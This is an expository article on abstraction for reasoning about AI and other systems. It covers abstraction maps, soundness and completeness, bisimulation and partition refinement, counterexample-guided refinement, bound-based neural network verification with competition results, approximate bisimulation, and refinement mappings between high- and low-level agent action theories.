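# Abstraction for explaining and reasoning about AI systems: deterministic and stochastic models

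## What an abstraction is and what it must preserve

An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that leaves out detail and still gives correct answers to the questions someone wants to ask. The detailed description is called the low-level model, and the simplified one that stands in for it is called the high-level model. For example, a low-level model of a computer chip describes its transistors and voltages, while a high-level model can describe one small part of the chip as a NAND gate, a component that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The forum post *What is Abstraction?* uses this example and notes that the high-level model treats voltages of 0.01 and 0.02 alike, as a logical zero. It also notes that, in rare cases, noise in the wires produces an output that the high-level model rules out. Even so, programmers can almost always reason about gates without running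 into problems.

*Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2018) gives three reasons why people who build or study AI systems want abstractions: to organize a large body of knowledge, to reduce the space to search, and to explain. A doctor can explain a heart disease in terms of the heart's parts or its molecules, but an explanation with too much detail is likely to fail when some detail changes. A planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can make a rough plan first and then fill in the details. An engineer may want to describe what a robot did in words its owner would use, or to find a short algorithm that matches what a neural network computes with millions of numbers.

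An abstraction is useful only if the high-level model is right about the things that matter. *A theory of abstraction* (Giunchiglia and Walsh, 1992) informally defines abstraction as mapping one representation of a problem onto a new one, which preserves certain desirable properties and is simpler to handle because it throws away details. The paper leaves simplicity informal. The theory below is mostly about which properties an abstraction must preserve and how to check that it does.

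### States and steps

A state describes the system at one moment, as completely as the model allows. A transition is a step from one state to the next. In a deterministic system, every state has exactly one successor. In a nondeterministic system, a state may have several, and the model lists them without their probabilities. A stochastic system attaches a probability to each successor. A nondeterministic model can therefore show what can happen and what must happen, while a stochastic model can also show how often.

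A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0 is about the smallest system that can illustrate the main ideas. It is deterministic and has four states.

Simplifying a model requires choosing an abstraction map, a function that sends each low-level state to the high-level state that represents it. The simplified model is smaller because several low-level states can share one high-level state. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used such a map in model checking, the automatic comparison of a system's possible behaviour with a specification. The map let them build a small version of a program's state space directly from the program text, without first constructing the full one. They also noted that it serves the same purpose as the function from concrete to abstract values in abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia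 Cousot introduced in the 1970s.

Any way of grouping states defines an abstraction map, even a useless one. We can compare two maps for the counter. The first keeps only the parity, so 0 and 2 become "even" and 1 and 3 become "odd". The second keeps only what an observer can tell if they cannot see the number but hear a bell whenever the counter is at 3, so 0, 1 and 2 become "silent" and 3 becomes "ringing".

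| State | Next state | Parity, now and next | Bell, now and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even, odd | silent, silent |
| 1 | 2 | odd, even | silent, silent |
| 2 | 3 | even, odd | silent, ringing |
| 3 | 0 | odd, even | ringing, silent |

### Stepping and then abstracting

The basic test of an abstraction map compares two routes from the same low-level state. Along one route the system takes a step and the observer then looks up the group of the result. Along the other the observer looks up the group first and lets the high-level model take the step. The map passes if both routes end in the same place from every state. With *T* for the low-level step, *T′* for the high-level step and *h* for the abstraction map, the condition is

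*h*(*T*(*s*)) = *T′*(*h*(*s*)) for every low-level state *s*.

Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes.

Parity meets the condition because even always leads to odd and odd always leads to even, so the high-level step is "switch". Meeting the condition for one step is enough for any number of steps, because the condition can be applied again to its own result: *h*(*T*(*T*(*s*))) = *T′*(*h*(*T*(*s*))) = *T′*(*T′*(*h*(*s*))), and so on. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes the same point for all finite sequences of steps in a more general setting. An observer who knows only the parity can therefore predict the parity a thousand steps ahead, and learning the exact number would not improve the forecast. An upper level like this "seems autonomous", as *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) puts it, because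 once it has a starting state it needs no updates from the lower level.

Grouping the states by the bell fails as an abstraction. States 0, 1 and 2 are all in the group "silent", but the next group is "silent" from 0 and 1 and "ringing" from 2. No function *T′* can return both answers for the input "silent".

A modeller who wants to keep the bell has to give "silent" two possible successors. The high-level model is then nondeterministic, although the counter underneath is still deterministic. The uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of groups. List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, make the general point that grouping states can turn a deterministic system into an indeterministic one, or the reverse. As an example of the reverse, a counter might jump at random from any even number to 1 or 3, and from any odd number to 0 or 2. Its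 next number is unpredictable, but grouping its states into even and odd gives a deterministic model, because the parity always alternates.

It is tempting to repair the bell model with a probability. In the long run the counter spends its silent moments equally at 0, 1 and 2, and only from 2 does the bell come next. So let the high-level model leave "silent" with probability 1/3 at each step. The chance of leaving on exactly the third step after entry is then the chance of staying twice and leaving once:

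2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15%.

The counter always leaves the silent group on the third step. It enters at 0, moves to 1, then to 2, and then the bell rings. The model gives the remaining 85% of the probability to outcomes that never happen: 1/3 to leaving on the first step, 2/9 to leaving on the second, and 8/27 to staying longer than three steps.

The model goes wrong because the group "silent" leaves out how long it has been since the last ring. The chance of a ring at the next step is zero just after a ring and one after three silent moments in a row. The 1/3 is an average over these cases, so a model that uses it at every step does not account for the wait so far. A process is Markovian if its present state alone fixes the odds of the next. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) states more generally that sorting the states of deterministic systems in classical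 mechanics into finitely many cells produces a stochastic process, which need not be Markovian.

Even so, the 1/3 model correctly implies that the bell rings a quarter of the time and that the average wait in the silent group is three steps. That is enough to estimate how fast the bell will wear out, but someone who has to put a hand inside the bell between rings cannot safely rely on the model. We can judge an abstraction only after fixing the questions it has to answer. In *Bridge and Bound* (Szałas, 2025), whoever makes the abstraction chooses the high-level vocabulary, guided by the queries that the result must answer.

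### Sound and complete

For many uses, a high-level model does not have to match the system step for step. One of two one-sided guarantees can be enough.

A high-level model is sound if every conclusion that follows from it with certainty also holds, once translated, at the low level. It must therefore allow everything the system can do. The nondeterministic bell model, in which silence may lead to silence or to a ring and a ring always leads to silence, is sound. It implies that the bell never rings twice in a row, which is true. But it also allows the bell to stay silent for ever, or to ring at every other step. Behaviour that the high-level model allows but the system cannot produce is spurious. Because the bell model allows such behaviour, some true conclusions cannot be derived from it, such as that the bell rings at every fourth step.

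A high-level model is complete if it allows only what the low level can produce. Any conclusion that is certain at the low level, and that the model can express, then follows from the model. A model can be complete without being sound. If nobody knows where the counter starts and the modeller assumes 3, the model contains one sequence, in which a ring is followed by three silences and the pattern repeats. The counter can produce that sequence, so the model is complete. It is not sound, because it implies that the bell rings at the start, which is false for three of the four possible starting points. The parity model is both sound and complete. If the starting point is unknown, it allows two sequences, one beginning with even and one with odd, and these are exactly the parity sequences the counter can produce.

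*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) defines soundness and completeness for agents that act, such as robots. If a sound high-level model guarantees that a sequence of actions is possible and reaches a goal, then there is a detailed way to carry out that sequence and reach the goal. If a complete high-level model offers no such guarantee for a sequence, then the low-level model does not guarantee success for any detailed version of it either. A user therefore needs soundness to rely on a plan, and completeness to conclude that no guaranteed plan exists. The formal definitions rest on bisimulation, which pairs states that look alike and requires every move from one state to have a matching move from the other. In models with probabilities, the probabilities must also agree.

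### False proofs and foreign cars

The logical study of abstraction began with programs that prove theorems. Banihashemi and colleagues credit David Plaisted's work from 1980 and 1981 as perhaps the first general theory of abstraction. Plaisted's mappings turned a set of logical clauses into a simpler set, so that every proof from the original clauses had a counterpart, possibly a simpler one, in the new set. A program could look for the simpler proof first and use it as an outline for the original one.

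One of these mappings gave several predicates the same name, and Plaisted saw that this could lead to unsupported conclusions. For example, if we start with the rules "Japanese cars are reliable" and "European cars are fast" and rename both kinds of car "foreign cars", the rules become "foreign cars are reliable" and "foreign cars are fast". It then follows that a European car is reliable, which the original rules don't support. Plaisted called this the "false proof" problem.

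Merging names can produce a contradiction. *A semantics for abstraction* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2003) gives the example of an object that is a cup and not a glass. If "cup" and "glass" are both replaced by "container", the object both is and is not a container. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the abstract theory can prove anything.

Tenenberg (1987), in *Preserving Consistency Across Abstraction Mappings*, proposed discarding the clauses that distinguish the merged predicates. This removes the rule about the reliability of Japanese cars, because no matching rule about European cars follows from the original theory. Rules that hold for both kinds of car can stay. "Foreign car" then means a Japanese or European car.

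Giunchiglia and Walsh unified this earlier work by classifying abstractions according to how they affect provability. An abstraction is theorem-increasing if the abstract version of every provable statement is also provable. It is theorem-decreasing if a statement is provable whenever its abstract version is, and theorem-constant if it meets both conditions. Banihashemi and colleagues compare theorem-decreasing abstractions to their sound abstractions, theorem-increasing ones to their complete abstractions, and theorem-constant ones to those that are both. Renaming the cars is theorem-increasing because it loses no theorems, though it adds some false ones.

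Nearly all the abstractions in use at the time were theorem-increasing rather than theorem-constant, so they allowed false proofs. Their users wanted hints, and a wrong hint only wasted time. ABSTRIPS, a planner from 1974, ignored the less critical preconditions of actions. In Giunchiglia and Walsh's reconstruction, the rule for walking through a door loses the condition that the door is open. A rough plan may then send the robot through a closed door, and the error shows up when the planner fills in the details. Plaisted found the performance of abstraction in theorem proving usually disappointing, and Giunchiglia and Walsh's experiments showed gains in many cases but not all.

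Contradictions are harder to dismiss. In *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) proved that contradictions can't be ruled out in advance, because practically every theorem-increasing abstraction then known makes some consistent set of axioms inconsistent. Nils Nilsson had held in a 1980 textbook that a contradictory abstract state causes no problems. Tenenberg replied that once a planner reaches such a state, nothing constrains its choice of actions. Giunchiglia and Walsh granted that a limited search may never reach the contradiction, but they regarded it as a sign that something has gone wrong and wanted the decision to ignore it made case by case while the program runs. Tolerating contradictions suits search, where a second stage checks the outline against the details. An explanation usually has no such check, so a person who hears that the European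 car is reliable will just believe it.

### From formulas to models

In *A Semantic Theory of Abstractions*, Nayak and Levy (1995) objected that classifying abstractions by theorems doesn't explain why an abstraction is justified. They started from models in the logician's sense, where a model is a state of affairs in which all the statements of a theory are true. The modeller first simplifies the state of affairs, then writes down formulas that describe the simplified version. In the car example, the modeller pictures a world that contains, say, a fast and unreliable European car, and relabels the car as foreign. The simplified world contains a fast and unreliable foreign car, so the rule that all foreign cars are reliable is false there and never gets written down. Nayak and Levy called abstractions that follow this order model-increasing, and showed that they yield no false proofs. Sound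 abstraction in the work of Banihashemi and colleagues is closely related.

Szałas's framework uses two bounds to determine what one can correctly conclude about foreign cars. The modeller supplies a bridging theory, here the statement that a foreign car is a Japanese or European car. The upper bound is the strongest statement in the new vocabulary that follows from the old rules, here that every foreign car is reliable or fast. The lower bound is the weakest statement in the new vocabulary from which the old rules follow, here that every foreign car is both reliable and fast. Renaming produced the lower bound. Plaisted's false proof treats it as a consequence of the original rules, when it is only a sufficient condition for them.

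These theories use different tools but face the same three tasks, which Belle poses as questions: how to define abstraction between a high-level and a low-level model, how to prove that the definition holds for two given models, and how to find a high-level model given only the low-level one and a target vocabulary. All three are easy to answer for the counter. The step-then-abstract condition is the definition, and checking it on all four states is the proof. Finding an abstraction takes a search through the 15 possible ways to group the states. Three groupings pass: keeping every state separate, which simplifies nothing, putting all four together, which removes every distinction between them, and grouping by parity. With ten states, there are already 115,975 groupings to try.

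## Grouping the states of deterministic and nondeterministic systems

An algorithm can find a good grouping of ten states without trying all 115,975 possibilities. It can start with only the distinctions the modeller wants to keep and add others where the transitions make them necessary. Its stopping test must be a version of the step-then-abstract condition that also works when a state has several successors.

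The example is a system with five states. It can move from state *a* to *b* or *c*. Both *b* and *c* lead to *d*, *d* leads to *e*, and *e* leads only to itself. Only *e* is labelled "fail".

### Simulation and bisimulation

One model simulates another if it can match every transition of the other. More exactly, a simulation is a set of pairs (*s*, *t*), where *s* is a state of the simulated model and *t* is a state of the model that simulates it. The two states in a pair have the same label, and whenever *s* has a transition to some *s′*, *t* has a transition to some *t′* such that (*s′*, *t′*) is also in the set. Because the new pair meets the same conditions, the second model can match the first for any number of steps.

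A bisimulation is a simulation that works in both directions. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2022) calls bisimulation the "gold standard" for deciding whether systems of this kind are equivalent.

If a high-level model simulates a low-level one, every low-level run has a high-level run with the same labels. Any guarantee about all runs of the high-level model therefore also holds for the low-level one. For example, if no high-level run reaches a failure, no low-level run does either. Possibilities transfer only from the low level to the high level, because the high-level model can reach every goal the low-level system can, but may also reach goals the low-level system cannot. With a bisimulation, guarantees and possibilities transfer in both directions, as do statements that combine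 them, such as "wherever the system goes, it can still return to the start".

Two separate simulations, one each way, are not enough for that. For example, suppose that after a coin, drinks machine A always offers both tea and coffee, while machine B sometimes offers both and sometimes only tea. Each machine can simulate the other, because B can move to a state that offers both drinks, and A can serve any drink that B serves. Yet "after a coin, the customer can always get coffee" is true of A and false of B. No bisimulation relates the two machines, because when B moves to the state that offers only tea, A can match that move only by going to its one state after a coin, where A can serve coffee and B cannot.

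In a deterministic system each state has only one move, so there is no choice about how to match it. When bisimilar states are grouped, states in the same group must therefore have the same label and move to states that also share a group. The parity grouping of the counter met this second condition.

### Splitting groups until they are stable

The partition refinement algorithm finds the groups of bisimilar states. It first groups the states by label, then looks for a group in which some states can step into a given group and others cannot. It splits that group in two and repeats the search until no such split remains. The grouping is then called stable.

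| Grouping | Group to test against | States that can step into it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, {*e*} | {*e*} | *d* and *e* | *d* leaves *a*, *b* and *c* |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*d*}, {*e*} | {*d*} | *b* and *c* | *a* leaves *b* and *c* |
| {*a*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*d*}, {*e*} | each in turn | all or none of every group | stop |

The result merges only *b* and *c*. Whether the system went through one or the other makes no difference to anything that happens later.

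The algorithm never separates bisimilar states. Two bisimilar states start in the same group because they have the same label. If one can step to a state in some group, the other can step to a bisimilar state, which is still in that group, so the test does not separate them. *Partition Refinement for Bisimilarity in CCP* (2012) states formally that when the splitting stops, two states share a group exactly when they are bisimilar. The result is therefore the coarsest stable grouping that respects the labels. A finite system allows only finitely many splits because each one adds a group.

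For a system with *n* states and *m* transitions, an early version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *mn*, while a 1987 version by Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan takes time proportional to *m* log *n*. When a group splits, their algorithm leaves the largest piece in place and moves the others. Each time a state moves, its new group is at most half the size of its old one, so in a system with a million states, no state moves more than 19 times. Groote and colleagues proved that no partition-refinement algorithm can be fundamentally faster, even on deterministic systems.

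Paige, Tarjan and Robert Bonic developed a faster method for deterministic systems with only one kind of action, like the counter. It finds the shortest repeating sequence of labels around each cycle. The counter's parity labels are even, odd, even, odd, so two groups are enough. Its bell labels are silent, silent, silent, ringing, which contain no shorter repeating sequence, so a model that predicts the bell exactly at every step needs all four states.

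### Over-approximation

Partition refinement needs a list of all the states, which may be too long to write down. A program with 40 yes-or-no variables has about 1.1 trillion states. And as in the bell example, the stable grouping may have as many groups as the original system has states.

The usual solution is to keep a coarse grouping and add a transition from group *B* to group *C* whenever at least one state in *B* can step to at least one state in *C*. The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the system can do and possibly more. It always simulates the system, because every low-level step has a matching step between groups.

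For the five-state system, let {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} be "working" and {*e*} be "failed". Working leads to working, because *a* leads to *b*, and to failed, because *d* leads to *e*. This model therefore allows a system in *a* to fail after one step or to work for ever. In the original system, *a* leads to *b* or *c*, then to *d*, then to *e*, so a system that starts in *a* always fails on its third step. The model allows failure after one step because it does not distinguish *a* from *d*, the only state that leads directly to *e*.

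A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If the over-approximation has no bad run, the system has none, because the model is sound. But a bad run in the over-approximation may be spurious, so someone has to check whether the system can produce it. Even this coarse model is enough to prove that the five-state system never recovers from a failure.

### Refining with counterexamples

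Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and others introduced in 2000, automates the check and the repair. *Exploiting Hierarchy in the Abstraction-Based Verification of Statecharts Using SMT Solvers* (2017) summarizes the procedure. A tool builds a coarse model and checks the requirement on it. If the requirement holds for the model, it holds for the system. Otherwise the tool takes a counterexample, which is a path through the groups that breaks the requirement, and looks for a real run of the system along that path. If it finds one, the system violates the requirement. If there is none, the tool splits a group to remove the spurious path and checks again.

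Suppose the requirement is that a system starting in *a* does not fail within two steps. The coarse model contains a counterexample, the path from working to failed. To test it, the tool starts with the set {*a*}, takes one step to {*b*, *c*}, and keeps any states in the failed group. Neither state is in that group, so the path is spurious.

*Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2009) explains how the tool decides where to split. State *a* is a dead end because the path reaches it but can't continue to failure. State *d* is "bad" because its step to *e* put the misleading transition in the model. The split has to separate *a* from *d*. States *b* and *c* are irrelevant to this path, so they can go on either side, but the basic rule puts them with *d*.

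The groups are now {*a*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*} and {*e*}, and the shortest route to failure takes two steps. The tool follows this route from *a* to *b* and *c* but again cannot continue, since only *d* leads to *e*. Separating *d* from *b* and *c* gives {*a*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*d*} and {*e*}. Every route from *a* to failure now takes three steps, so the requirement holds. If the requirement had been that the system never fails, the tool would have found a real run through *b* and *d* and reported it.

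In this case the loop produces the same groups as partition refinement, but it often stops much earlier because it is used to answer only one question. Two groups are enough to determine whether a failed system stays failed.

Where a tool puts irrelevant states can affect how many splits it needs. In one of Giacobazzi and Ranzato's examples, the basic rule leaves another spurious path and forces a second split, while grouping the irrelevant states with the dead end removes all the spurious paths at once. When the states are the contents of a program's memory, finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so tools use rules of thumb and sometimes split too much. Giacobazzi and Ranzato also give a way to reverse needless splits by merging two groups that have the same predecessor groups and the same successor groups, which creates no new kind of spurious path.

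A program with numerical variables has too many states to sort one at a time, so a tool looks for a formula that separates dead ends from bad states. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) shows how to extract such a formula from a proof that two conditions contradict each other. Using the inequalities from one of its examples, suppose that the dead ends, which the path can reach, satisfy *y* ≥ 1 and *z* ≥ *x* + 2*y* + 2, while the bad states, from which the path could continue, satisfy *x* ≥ 0 and *z* ≤ 2. The formula *z* ≥ *x* + 4 is true of every dead end and of no bad state. It also leaves out *y*, which appears in only one of the two conditions. The tool can use this formula to split the group.

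The same loop can guide an investigation into why an automated agent made a particular decision. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), the investigator starts with a trivial abstraction, refines it by asking factual and counterfactual questions, and stops when there is enough detail to reach a finding.

### Ignoring the number of steps

Many questions do not depend on how many steps a change takes. Under a stutter bisimulation, several moves from one state can match a single move from an equivalent state, provided that all but the last stay among equivalent states. A move between equivalent states needs no match.

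Under this definition, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and {*e*} is an acceptable grouping. *d* can move to *e*, and *a* can also reach *e* by going through *b* and *d*, staying in the working group until the last step. The bell grouping, which failed the step-by-step test, passes too. Every silence leads to a ring and every ring to a silence, so a two-state model that alternates between them is correct if we ignore the number of steps.

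The model doesn't preserve properties that depend on the number of steps. For example, "the system fails on the third step" is true from *a* and false from *b*, though both states are in the working group. In temporal logic, the formal language for such properties, the statements that the model may not preserve are those that use the operator "next".

A plain stutter bisimulation can also lose guarantees that something will eventually happen. If *a* could repeat itself indefinitely, failure would no longer be certain, but the grouping would still pass because a move from *a* to itself stays within the group. A stricter version requires that either every state in a group can stay there for ever or none can, which would separate *a* from the others. This version preserves guarantees about eventual outcomes, but still not statements that use "next".

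### Intervals and neural networks

A neural network's internal states are hard to list and group because its units take real-number values. Abstract interpretation, the Cousots' method of program analysis, handles such systems by describing sets of states, for example by an interval like "between −1 and 2". Intervals can overlap, so they are more flexible than a grouping, in which each state belongs to exactly one group.

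Two functions connect the levels. The abstraction function α sends a set of values to its tightest description, and the concretization function γ sends a description to all the values that fit it. They form a Galois connection if, for every set *S* and description *D*,

α(*S*) ≤ *D* exactly when *S* ⊆ γ(*D*),

where ≤ means "at least as precise as". For the set {−1, 0.5, 2}, α gives the interval [−1, 2], and γ turns this back into all the numbers from −1 to 2. The round trip has added values, but it has lost none.

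The ideal way to apply a computation *f* to a description *D* is α(*f*(γ(*D*))), which means taking everything that fits *D*, applying *f*, and describing the result as tightly as possible. Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that when states are grouped, the transitions between groups in an over-approximation are exactly this ideal. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so inputs in [−1, 2] give outputs in [0, 2].

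The interval method loses precision when several units depend on the same input. For example, a network that adds ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) computes the absolute value of *x*. If *x* lies in [−1, 1], each unit has the range [0, 1], and adding the intervals gives [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. The interval method does not track that the two units can't both be active, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5.

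There are two remedies. One is to split the input range. The unit for *x* outputs 0 on [−1, 0], the unit for −*x* outputs 0 on [0, 1], and the sum stays within [0, 1] on both halves. The other is to bound each unit by a linear function of the input instead of a constant. On [−1, 1], ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and leaves an upper bound of 1 without splitting.

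Most of the leading verification tools combine the two. The annual VNN-COMP competition gives them networks, properties and time limits. Many of the properties concern robustness, for example that no small change to a given image's pixels alters its classification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on linear bounds with systematic splitting, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the regular track.

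The same tool won again the following year on a larger set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers built over two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entrant that used linear bounds without splitting managed 544 proofs. A tool that used plain intervals with splitting came last with 254, but a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, so its rank is weak evidence of how well intervals work.

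These figures depend heavily on which problems the organizers and participants choose. The networks range from collision-avoidance controllers with 300 neurons each to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the competition, whose architecture is related to that of language models, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, because larger ones are hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues also describe six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per problem and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. One of the six classifiers labeled 57% of small photographs correctly, and the tool could certify the correct answer for only 35%.

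Whether an approximation is over or under matters as much here as it did for the five states. The entrant SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples. Samples can miss the extremes, so its estimate is an under-approximation, and a result that a property holds is not a proof. Even a sound method proves something only about the low-level model it starts from. Many tools model networks with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another.

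Some researchers have applied related methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes, shapes that keep track of how values vary together, to check whether GPT-2's choice of next word fragment stays the same under small changes to its internal representation. The version of GPT-2 tested has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. The method widens its bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, random sampling and deliberate attacks found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the headline success rate was 40%, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Such tests can support the choice of safety factor but can't prove that it is large enough.

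A certificate of this kind covers one question about one region of inputs. People who ask for an explanation usually want a short high-level model of what the network computes, which the certificate does not provide.

### Staying within a stated distance

Even bisimulation is too strict for a thermostat or a vehicle. If two models must produce exactly the same temperature at every step, rounding one model's output to a tenth of a degree makes them different. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) notes that exact equality is a strong requirement when distances between outputs are meaningful, and adopts a relaxed version of bisimulation developed by Antoine Girard and George Pappas.

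For deterministic systems, an ε-approximate bisimulation is a set of pairs of low-level and high-level states with three properties. Every starting state on either side has a partner, the successors of a pair also form a pair, and the two states in a pair are at most ε apart. The error may vary from step to step but can't build up beyond ε.

Suppose a system halves its value at each step, and the high-level model does the same but rounds the result to the nearest tenth. If the two values are at most 0.1 apart, halving leaves them at most 0.05 apart and rounding adds at most another 0.05, so they stay within 0.1 of each other at every later step. If the high-level model always stays more than 0.1 away from a dangerous value, the real system never reaches that value.

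The argument works because halving shrinks old errors. In general, if any two runs of a system converge, a fine enough grid of high-level states can achieve any ε above zero. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) studies when nonlinear control systems have such approximations.

If a system doubles its value at every step and the values have no upper limit, no fixed ε works, because every error eventually grows past it. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) let the permitted error depend on the state. They divide the numbers from 1 upwards into the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and represent each range by its midpoint. Doubling sends each range exactly onto the next, and the error never exceeds a third of the midpoint.

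Allowing the error to vary across values also reduces the number of high-level states. For values between 1 and 16, a uniform error of 0.5 requires 32 states. If the user needs that precision only near 1 and accepts an error of 3 near 13, eight are enough. Coppola and colleagues find such models automatically with a loop that proposes a model, searches for a counterexample and refines the model where it fails. In their experiments, the resulting models were up to 50% smaller than standard grids.

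## Abstracting what an agent can do: high-level actions as low-level programs

Grouping states suits systems in which a high-level step corresponds to one low-level step, or to several steps that make no difference at the high level. The actions of a robot or a delivery driver often fit neither pattern. "Deliver the parcel" stands for a short procedure, such as unloading the parcel and then getting a signature. There may be several ways to do this, and partway through, the world may be in a state that the high-level description leaves out.

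Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance proposed a definition of abstraction for agents' actions in *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2017) and have extended it several times since. They translate each high-level action into a low-level program and require the two levels to agree whenever one of these programs finishes.

### Situations, fluents and programs

The framework uses the situation calculus, a logical language that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969 for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a possible history of actions starting from an initial situation *S*₀. If an agent performs action *a* in situation *s*, the result is the situation do(*a*, *s*). A fluent is a property that actions can change, such as whether a shipment is at a particular location, so it can be true in one situation and false in another.

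A theory in this language has three main parts. The initial facts describe *S*₀. A precondition axiom for each action gives the exact conditions under which the action is possible. A successor state axiom for each fluent gives the exact conditions under which the fluent is true after an action. For example:

Delivered(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) is true exactly when *a* = deliver(*x*) or Delivered(*x*, *s*) is true.

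In words, a shipment counts as delivered after an action if that action delivered it or if it already counted as delivered. The axiom covers every action, so nobody has to add that driving a truck doesn't undo a delivery. Successor state axioms solve the frame problem, which is the need to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

The initial facts may leave some details unspecified. Each way of filling in all of these details gives one scenario, which logicians call a model. Actions are deterministic in the basic framework, so a scenario determines the result of every sequence of actions. A conclusion is certain if it is true in every scenario, and possible if it is true in at least one.

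Programs in the language Golog combine actions into procedures. A program can perform actions in sequence, test a condition, choose between two subprograms, pick an object to act on, or repeat a subprogram any number of times. ConGolog, the extension the framework uses, can also interleave programs. The agent makes the choices, so "pick a road to the next town and take it" is a single program with one possible run for each road the agent can take.

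### A delivery at two levels

In the main example, a driver has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. The high-level theory describes the trip in terms of routes. Route A leads from the warehouse to a junction called L2, and Routes B and C lead from L2 to the café. The high-level actions are takeRoute and deliver. Taking a route requires the shipment to be where the route starts, and a priority shipment can't take Route B. Delivering requires the shipment to be at its destination.

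The low-level theory contains individual roads, some of which may be closed, and the actions takeRoad, unload and getSignature. A driver can take any open road from the shipment's current location, except a road to location L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment. The driver can unload the shipment only at its destination, and can get a signature only once the shipment is off the truck.

A refinement mapping connects the two theories. It translates every high-level action into a low-level program and every high-level fluent into a low-level formula.

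| High-level term | Low-level translation |
|---|---|
| takeRoute, for Route A | pick a road to L1 and take it, then pick a road from L1 to the end of the route and take it |
| takeRoute, for Route B | the same, through L3 |
| takeRoute, for Route C | the same, through L4 |
| deliver | unload, then getSignature |
| Delivered | Unloaded and Signed |
| Priority | BadWeather or Express |
| location, destination, route connections | the same at the low level |

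The mapping translates a longer formula by replacing each fluent in it with its translation, and a sequence of actions by running their programs one after another. Although the mapping goes from the high level to the low level, it also lets an observer describe a low-level situation in high-level terms by checking which of the translated fluents are true.

The framework's one restriction on programs is that the actions the agent has already performed must determine what remains to be done. This allows "unload, then either get a signature or take a photo" but rules out "either unload and get a signature, or unload and take a photo", because in the second program, knowing that the agent has unloaded is not enough to determine whether the signature or the photo remains.

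### Matching the two levels

The definition of a match adapts bisimulation to the mapping. Let *s* be a situation in a high-level scenario and *t* a situation in a low-level scenario. A bisimulation relative to the refinement mapping is a set of pairs (*s*, *t*) that all meet three conditions:

1. Every high-level fluent is true in *s* exactly when its translation is true in *t*.
2. If a high-level action is possible in *s*, its program has at least one complete run from *t* such that the situations after the action and after the run also form a pair in the set.
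3. If the program for a high-level action has a complete run from *t*, the action is possible in *s*, and the situations after the action and after the run form a pair in the set.

Two scenarios match if such a set contains the pair of their initial situations.

These conditions compare the levels only at the end of each program. While the driver is taking Route A, the shipment passes through L1, but in the matching high-level scenario it moves from the warehouse to L2 in one step and is never at L1. This would not be allowed in a stutter bisimulation, which requires the intermediate states to be equivalent to the starting state. The looser definition lets one action stand for a whole procedure, but it guarantees nothing about what happens during that procedure. Even if a high-level theory implies that a dangerous cargo never enters the city centre, the truck may still drive through the centre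 between two stops.

The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every low-level scenario has a matching high-level scenario, and a complete abstraction if every high-level scenario has a matching low-level one. Each definition allows conclusions to carry over between the two levels.

| | Certain conclusions carry over | Possibilities carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | from the high level to the low level | from the low level to the high level |
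| Complete | from the low level to the high level | from the high level to the low level |

To prove the first entry, suppose the high-level theory implies that a plan is possible and reaches a goal, and take any low-level scenario. By soundness, this scenario has a matching high-level scenario, and the plan works there. Applying condition 2 once for each action gives a run of the translated plan in the low-level scenario. By condition 1, the translated goal is true at the end of that run.

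A planner can therefore rely on a sound theory. If the theory is also complete, what counts as a solution is the same at both levels. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) states this for programs meant to solve a whole family of problems: such a program solves the high-level problem exactly when its translation solves the low-level one.

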